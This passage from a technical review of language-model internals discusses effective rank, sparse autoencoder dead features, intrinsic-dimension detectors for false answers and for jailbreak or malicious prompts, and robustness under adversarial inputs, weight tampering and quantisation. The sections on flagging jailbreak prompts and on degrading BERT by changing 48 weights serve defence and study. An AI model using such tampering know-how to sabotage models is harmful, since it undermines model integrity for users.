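| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs produce more dead features, but effective rank can't be the only reason. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, yet when $k$ is 32, 46% of the features are dead at one layer and 0.3% at the other.

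The proposed cause is that feature directions are random at the start of training, so much of their length lies where the data hardly vary. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 43% of its length within any given 768 of them. Features that happen to rank among the top $k$ receive updates that turn them towards the data, which can more than double their values. The others receive no updates from the reconstruction loss and fall further behind. This account fits the results, but the paper leaves the causal mechanism open.

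### Starting in the active subspace

The remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts every feature where the data vary. It finds the 768 strongest directions of the centred vectors, stacks them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and projects the random starting directions onto them:

$$W_d\leftarrow W_d\,VV^\top,\qquad W_e=W_d^\top ,$$

with one feature per row of $W_d$. Training can still move the features out of this subspace.

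On layer 15, with $k=50$, starting the autoencoder in a subspace that matches the data cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. An existing method, which adds a loss term to revive dead features, left 55. The reconstruction error fell from 0.334 to 0.317, compared with 0.322 for the existing method. Starting in a random subspace made the autoencoder worse, so the match to the data matters. On the residual stream, the method made little difference.

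The improvement is less complete elsewhere. At layer 7, active subspace initialisation left 5,308 features dead, compared with 98 for the existing method, although its reconstruction was still better. With a million features, it needed a different optimiser, SparseAdam, to reduce the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. SparseAdam updates only the active features, so old momentum doesn't keep moving inactive ones in outdated directions.

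The new features could miss concepts in weak directions. This risk is relatively low for attention outputs, because 39.1% of their directions are enough to recover 99% of the loss. But that is about 1,600 directions, twice as many as the method starts from. The paper compares the two dictionaries in the weak subspace and reports no loss of coverage. Even so, fewer dead features and a 5% lower error are mainly gains in efficiency, and they don't establish that the features explain the model better.

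### Can dimension reveal false answers?

Yin and colleagues use intrinsic dimension as a signal of whether a model's answer is correct. They had Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to the last token's state in each answer. They expected wrong answers to have a higher local dimension because these mix the human-written prompt with the model's own text, which is distributed differently. As expected, the average estimate was higher for wrong answers, at 12.4 versus 9.4 for correct ones on TriviaQA and 16.6 versus 14.5 on CoQA.

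They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher estimate than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four datasets without worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, corrected for uneven density | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Local dimension, standard estimator | 0.737 | 0.751 |
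| Entropy over the meanings of ten sampled answers | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Entropy over the ten answers themselves | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

The advantage over the best entropy method nearly disappears when the prompt includes five worked examples. For the 7B model, the scores are 0.791 and 0.781 on TriviaQA and 0.729 and 0.728 on HotpotQA. For the 13B model on HotpotQA, entropy scores higher, 0.781 to 0.769.

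It is also doubtful that the method measures local dimension. It uses 500 neighbours, a quarter of the answers, and detection kept improving as the neighbourhood grew towards the whole dataset. At that scale, an isolated answer gets a higher estimate because its distances to its neighbours are similar, with ratios close to 1. The method may therefore detect wrong answers because they are less typical. It also works almost as well with neighbours from a different dataset, which fits this explanation. Comparing the method with a detector that uses only each answer's distance from the average answer would test it.

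Yin and colleagues label an answer correct if its wording overlaps enough with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer can count as wrong. They report similar results with other criteria, but an answer's length and final word could still affect both the label and the estimate.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the trained classifier's weak results and a t-SNE plot that showed no separation cast doubt on a general truth direction. Neither is a good test for such a direction. The classifier has several layers and may have overfitted its 3,000 examples. t-SNE is designed to preserve which points are neighbours, so a direction with little variance can easily be lost in the plot.

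### Flagging malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues applied the same idea to prompts written to make a model misbehave. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, estimated the intrinsic dimension of its tokens at every layer with GRIDE, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting profile. They used three datasets, each with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. They compared the profile with the average entropy of next-token predictions read from each layer, and with two models built to screen prompts.

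| Dataset | Dimension profile | Entropy profile | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The comparison with the screening models is unfair because the linear classifiers were trained on labelled prompts from the same datasets and the screening models were not. Entropy is a more useful baseline, and it did better than the dimension profile on two of the three datasets. For jailbreak prompts between 100 and 500 tokens, the dimension profile fell to 59–68%, while entropy reached 88–98%.

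The classifier may also recognise the source of a text instead of its intent. The benign prompts in the attack dataset come from the Pile, a general text collection, so they probably differ from the attacks in format, vocabulary and style, all of which can change the estimated dimension. Dimension also rises with surprisal, so the classifier could flag unusual but harmless text. Classifiers trained on one dataset did transfer to others, which is some evidence of a common signal. But comparing them with a baseline that uses only prompt length and word counts would show whether detecting this signal requires hidden states.

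Accuracy on balanced data is also a poor measure of how useful the classifier would be in practice. Suppose 1% of prompts are malicious and the classifier correctly classifies 94% of each kind. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would flag 94 of the 100 malicious ones and 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about six in seven flagged prompts would be harmless.

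## Does low effective rank make learned features more or less robust?

Low effective rank can make a model more robust to one kind of change and less robust to another. A robust model has to handle new kinds of input, inputs that someone has altered to fool it, and changes to its own activations or weights, such as rounding. A classifier can use intrinsic dimension to flag an unusual prompt, but this doesn't show whether dimensionality affects how well the model handles that prompt.

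### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose a classifier separates two classes using 101 features. One strong feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and each of 100 weak features averages +0.1 and −0.1. The features vary independently around these averages, so the data spread over 101 directions. If the classifier weights each feature by its average in the first class and sums the results, members of that class score $1+100\times0.1\times0.1=2$ on average.

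An attacker who can lower every feature by 0.2 lowers this score by $0.2\times(1+100\times0.1)=2.2$, which is enough to flip the answer. A classifier that discards the weak features has a score of 1 before the attack and 0.8 after it. Discarding directions also removes noise. If noise spreads equally over 4,096 coordinates, projecting it onto 100 directions leaves 16% of its length.

However, the weak features help if the attacker is limited by the total length of the change. The shortest change that brings the score to zero has length $2/\sqrt2=1.41$ when the classifier uses every feature, and 1 when it uses only the strong one. A representation without the weak features is also useless for a later task that depends on one of them.

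### Longer pretraining and unfamiliar instructions

Li and colleagues tested whether a higher effective rank goes with worse performance on unfamiliar data. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on about 161,000 conversations from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Longer pretraining lowered the loss on held-out conversations of the same kind, but not on AlpacaFarm, a separate set of instructions. Li and colleagues describe the AlpacaFarm loss as increasing in one part of the paper and as levelling off in another.

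They also fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. With longer pretraining, the win rate of the Anthropic-HH version fell from 14% to 9%, while the effective rank of the checkpoints rose.

This is weak evidence that a high effective rank makes a model less robust. The win rate compares the Anthropic-HH version with the AlpacaFarm version, which was trained on similar instructions. The Anthropic-HH version could therefore lose more often because the AlpacaFarm version's answers improved, even if the Anthropic-HH version's answers got no worse.

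Longer training also changes many things besides effective rank. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that long pretraining can make models adapt worse to fine-tuning and to simple perturbations of their weights. Its theory predicts the most damage when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are misaligned, and does not include the effective rank of hidden states. Because effective rank both rises and falls during pretraining, researchers could separate its effect from the other effects of longer training by fine-tuning checkpoints that have the same effective rank but different amounts of training.

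### Losing features that a new task needs

Older work studied the opposite danger, that fine-tuning makes representations too narrow. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020), Aghajanyan and colleagues define representational collapse as the loss of a pretrained model's generally useful representations during fine-tuning. The model keeps what the current task needs but loses information that other tasks could use. They measured this with probing experiments on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rather than by distance from the original representations, because a large change need not be harmful.

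Their definition of representational collapse depends on how useful the representations are, not on the spectrum. Fine-tuning could remove directions that encode grammar and add equally many that distinguish individual instructions, leaving the effective rank unchanged. So the higher effective rank that Li and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning doesn't rule out representational collapse in this sense.

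*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) adds a penalty when representations move away from their pretrained values. The penalty improved fine-tuning and kept the representations more diverse. But it restrains all kinds of change, so the improvement may not come from the greater diversity. According to the paper, resetting the top layers can also improve fine-tuning, so preserving every layer isn't always desirable.

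### Neural collapse

Image classifiers allow a more direct comparison because their last layers often undergo neural collapse. As training continues, the representations of all images in a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible. With $K$ equally common classes, these points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle.

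This is very different from collapse to a single direction. The variation within each class disappears, but for 100 classes the centred representations spread equally along 99 directions, so the effective rank is 99 and the top share of variance is about 1%. A language model whose vocabulary is much larger than its number of coordinates, such as gpt-oss-120b, can't have an exact simplex with one corner per token.

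Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that neural collapse helps a network recognise unfamiliar images but makes its features less useful for classifying them. Collapse pulls each class into a tight cluster, which leaves more empty space where an unfamiliar image can stand out but also erases differences within the class that a new task might need.

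They trained networks on 100 classes of images and tested them on eight other datasets. Each network has an encoder followed by a projector. A penalty on close neighbours keeps the encoder's outputs spread out, while the projector has two layers with frozen weights that encourage collapse. To test transfer, they trained a new classifier on each part's output. To test detection, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. In the table, a lower collapse score means tighter clusters.

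| Network | Part | Collapse score | Transfer error | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-T | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

The trade-off appears in all three networks, but the encoder and projector differ in more than their degree of collapse. The projector comes later in the network, and Harun and colleagues designed it to impede transfer. Even the best projector accepts almost two thirds of unfamiliar images as familiar.

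Comparisons between whole networks are less clear. In VGG17, replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation reduced collapse in the encoder and cut the transfer error by 10 points. But batch normalisation could harm transfer independently of collapse, because it relies on statistics from the training images, which may not suit new ones. In ViT-T, the only transformer in the table, the encoder had a much higher collapse score than an ordinary version of the network (5.77 versus 2.47), but the transfer error was almost the same (52.63% versus 52.68%).

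### Adversarial images

Early work on image classifiers suggested that low-dimensional features also resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, added a penalty that pushes hidden representations $a$ towards a low-dimensional subspace. During training, a matrix $W$ of limited rank tries to reproduce each representation, and the network pays for the error

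$$\|W^\top(a+b)-(a+b)\|^2 ,$$

where $b$ is a learned shift. A second term keeps the representations from shrinking to zero, which would make the error trivially small.

The networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The attacks then changed every pixel by at most 8/255 or 20/255 of its full range. A direct attack uses the target network's gradients to find a damaging change, while a transferred attack uses changes found without those gradients. The table shows accuracy after 20 steps of each attack.

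| Network | Layers with penalty | Direct, 8/255 | Direct, 20/255 | Transferred, 8/255 | Transferred, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 31.0% | 4.5% | | |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 78.5% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 26.7% | 2.3% | | |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 31.3% | 15.7% | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 37.6% | 23.6% | 62.5% | 25.8% |

ResNet-50 kept 95.4% accuracy on unaltered images, but its large gain in robustness is probably inflated by gradient masking, in which the penalty makes gradients less useful for finding harmful changes while leaving the model vulnerable to them. A direct attack can make every change that a transferred attack can, so a good one should do at least as much damage. Here it did far less, and it hardly got stronger when the limit rose from 8/255 to 20/255. ResNet-18 shows no such warning sign, so its improvement of 5 to 11 points at 8/255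 is more believable.

Even without the penalty, about ten directions held most of the variance before the final layer, which is roughly what neural collapse predicts for ten classes. The penalty at that layer therefore mostly removed directions that held little variance.

A certified guarantee avoids the problem of weak attacks because it proves that no change within a given limit can alter the answer. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the low dimensionality of natural images to obtain stronger guarantees. One step converts a limit on the change to each coordinate into a limit on the change's length. In $d$ dimensions, a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per coordinate can have length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. After projection onto $k$ directions, the maximum length is between $\varepsilon\sqrt k$ and $\varepsilon\sqrt d$,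 depending on the directions, so low rank alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

*A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) instead reduced the rank of the training images. This made ResNet-50 more robust on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and training on adversarial images worked better. Removing the weak components of ImageNet images made no visible difference at rank 100, but training on the reduced images lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 4.3%. As in the example with 101 features, an attacker can exploit weak components that help on ordinary inputs.

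### From images to language models

Two papers from 2025 apply related ideas to language models. One of them, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, proposes removing principal components from each input's representation separately. When one direction dominates, this can raise the effective rank of what remains, so an improvement in robustness would count against the idea that low dimensionality itself protects a model.

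*Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines models with compressed, low-rank weights. For layer $i$, with loss $\ell$ and hidden state $h_i$, it computes an attribution score from

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,h_i ,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the layer's state were suppressed. It then compares the scores on ordinary sentences with those on adversarial versions from AdvGLUE++. A large difference shows that the attack changed the layer's estimated influence, not necessarily that it changed the answer. Massive activations could also distort the score, because multiplying by $h_i$ turns a tiny change in the gradient along a huge coordinate into a large difference.

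Low-rank weights are also different from low-rank hidden states. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites work by Langenberg and colleagues, who found that adversarial training tends to make weight matrices sparse and low-rank. Pushing the matrices towards low rank also made networks more robust to adversarial inputs. *The Grokked Illusion* itself, however, links a higher effective rank in attention and MLP weights to greater robustness against injected noise.

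For a linear map with singular values $\sigma_i$, a random input change of length $\varepsilon$ produces an average squared output change of $\varepsilon^2\sum_i\sigma_i^2/d$. The most damaging change of the same length produces $\varepsilon^2\sigma_1^2$. The ratio of the lengths of these output changes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{\text{stable rank}}} .$$

In 4,096 dimensions, this ratio is 1 if all directions pass through equally and 64 if only one does. A low stable rank therefore makes the worst case worse relative to random noise. It doesn't determine the size of either effect, because the whole map may also become weaker. Langenberg and colleagues penalize the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, so their penalty shrinks the largest one too. Their networks may be more robust because the maps amplify less rather than because they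 use fewer directions.

### Forty-eight numbers in BERT

Dominant coordinates can make a model seriously vulnerable to internal changes. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the learned factors and constants in the layer normalisation that ends each BERT layer. They selected coordinates where both values are at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers, with looser criteria for BERT-large and RoBERTa. BERT-base has two such coordinates, so setting their factors and constants to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 numbers in the model.

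The table gives the loss on masked words, which these models learn to fill in.

| Model | Numbers changed | Intact | Outliers disabled | As many random coordinates disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

BERT-base's loss rises from the equivalent of choosing among about 10 equally likely words to choosing among 93, and RoBERTa's rises from about 7 words to more than 2,500.

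The damage depends on more than size. Zeroing the 24 largest constants in BERT-base, along with their factors, raised the loss only to 3.42. Disabling the outliers in just the first or last layer also did little, but the damage grew as Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them in more layers. They conclude that the model relies on large values in the same position throughout its layers.

Removing the outliers also made BERT's representation space more uniform. A more even spread of directions therefore does not make the model more robust if the rest of the network depends on an uneven spread.

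Disabling both coordinates after fine-tuning BERT for a task lowered scores across nine GLUE evaluations by 8.6 to 44.1 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the final scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The model can mostly learn to do without these coordinates, as other models can learn to do without massive activations. GPT-2 was less sensitive to losing one coordinate, which raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

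Kovaleva and colleagues point out that someone with access to a model's files could degrade the model by changing very few weights. They recommend storing a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents, and checking the file against it before use.

### Why rounding depends on coordinates

Large coordinates also cause errors without an attacker when numbers are quantised, meaning stored in fewer bits to save memory and computing time. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range between zero and the largest magnitude into 127 equal steps. In LLaMA2-7B, where the largest massive activation is 2,622 and the median magnitude is 0.2, each step would be 20.6. Every value with magnitude below 10.3 would round to zero, including almost all ordinary coordinates. A 4-bit scheme with seven steps on each side of zero would have steps of 375.

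If only the first token has massive activations, a separate scale for each token protects the others. The first token still loses its small coordinates, but its state is nearly the same in every prompt anyway. This doesn't work in BERT, where up to 95% of tokens have unusually large values in the outlier coordinates. One option there is to store those few coordinates at higher precision. Another is to divide a large coordinate by a constant $s_j$ and multiply the corresponding weights by it:

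$$x_jw_j=\frac{x_j}{s_j}\,(s_jw_j).$$

The result is the same before rounding, but the weights now have a wider range and become harder to round.

A rotation can instead spread the large value over all coordinates, and the next weight matrix can include the inverse rotation to undo it. Spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a value of 2,622 becomes about 41 in each, and the 8-bit quantization step falls from 20.6 to 0.32.

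Rotation can make a layer much easier to quantise without changing its singular values, so its top share and effective rank stay the same. The rounding problem therefore comes from a dominant direction that lies along one or a few coordinates, not from low effective rank itself.

### Do only seven directions survive?

Instead of looking at the states themselves, we can ask how a small change in an early layer affects the final one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer they computed the Jacobian $J_\ell$ from the layer's input to its output. Multiplying the Jacobians gives the effect of a change at layer $\ell$ on the last of Llama's 32 layers, which they number from 0:

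$$P_\ell=J_{31}J_{30}\cdots J_\ell .$$

They computed effective rank from squared singular values and got about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. They conclude that of 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end", and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output.

But effective rank can be low even when no direction has disappeared. Suppose six directions pass through with strength 1 and the other 4,090 with strength 1/250. The effective rank is 6.8 when computed from squared singular values and about 1,270 when computed from unsquared ones. A feature that arrives 250 times weaker can still affect the prediction if the output map gives it enough weight.

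The calculation also discards weak directions. For Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values to make the products manageable. The effective rank could therefore never exceed 512, and the true value for the last layer may be well above 436. In the example, this truncation would delete 3,584 directions but lower the result only from 6.8 to 6.1.

They also ran each block on the last token's state by itself. This leaves out the information that attention brings in from other tokens in a real prompt, and the many routes by which a change to an earlier token can reach the last one. The calculation also appears to multiply Jacobians averaged over 1,000 texts. If a layer passes a direction with strength +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the rest, the average is zero, even though the direction survives in every text.

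Even an exact Jacobian describes only small changes around one input. A helix has one direction of movement at each point but spans three dimensions as a whole. Similarly, different prompts could be sensitive to different features, so seven strong directions for each prompt would not mean that the whole model has only seven features.

The result still shows something important about training. At random initialisation, the effective rank for the full depth of OLMo is about 326. By the end of pretraining it is about 42, with the same architecture and the same truncation. The products also depend on a specific structure in the trained Jacobians, which a small matrix can illustrate:

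$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix stretches one direction about tenfold and nearly flattens another because of the 10 in the corner, even though both eigenvalues are 0.5. Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each layer's Jacobian in a similar triangular form. When they removed the part above the diagonal, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling that part instead lowered the rank to 2.5, and replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216. They changed only the linear approximation, so we don't know how these changes would affect the model's predictions.

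The concentration matters for robustness even if weak directions still affect the last layer. Stable rank can't exceed the effective rank computed from squared singular values, so an effective rank of 6.7 implies that the worst small change in the approximation has at least about 25 times as much effect as a typical random change of the same length. Random noise in the first layer would mostly fall along directions that have little influence on the last. An attacker who could edit the hidden state directly could do much more damage by targeting the strongest direction, but one who can only choose words may not be able to produce that change.
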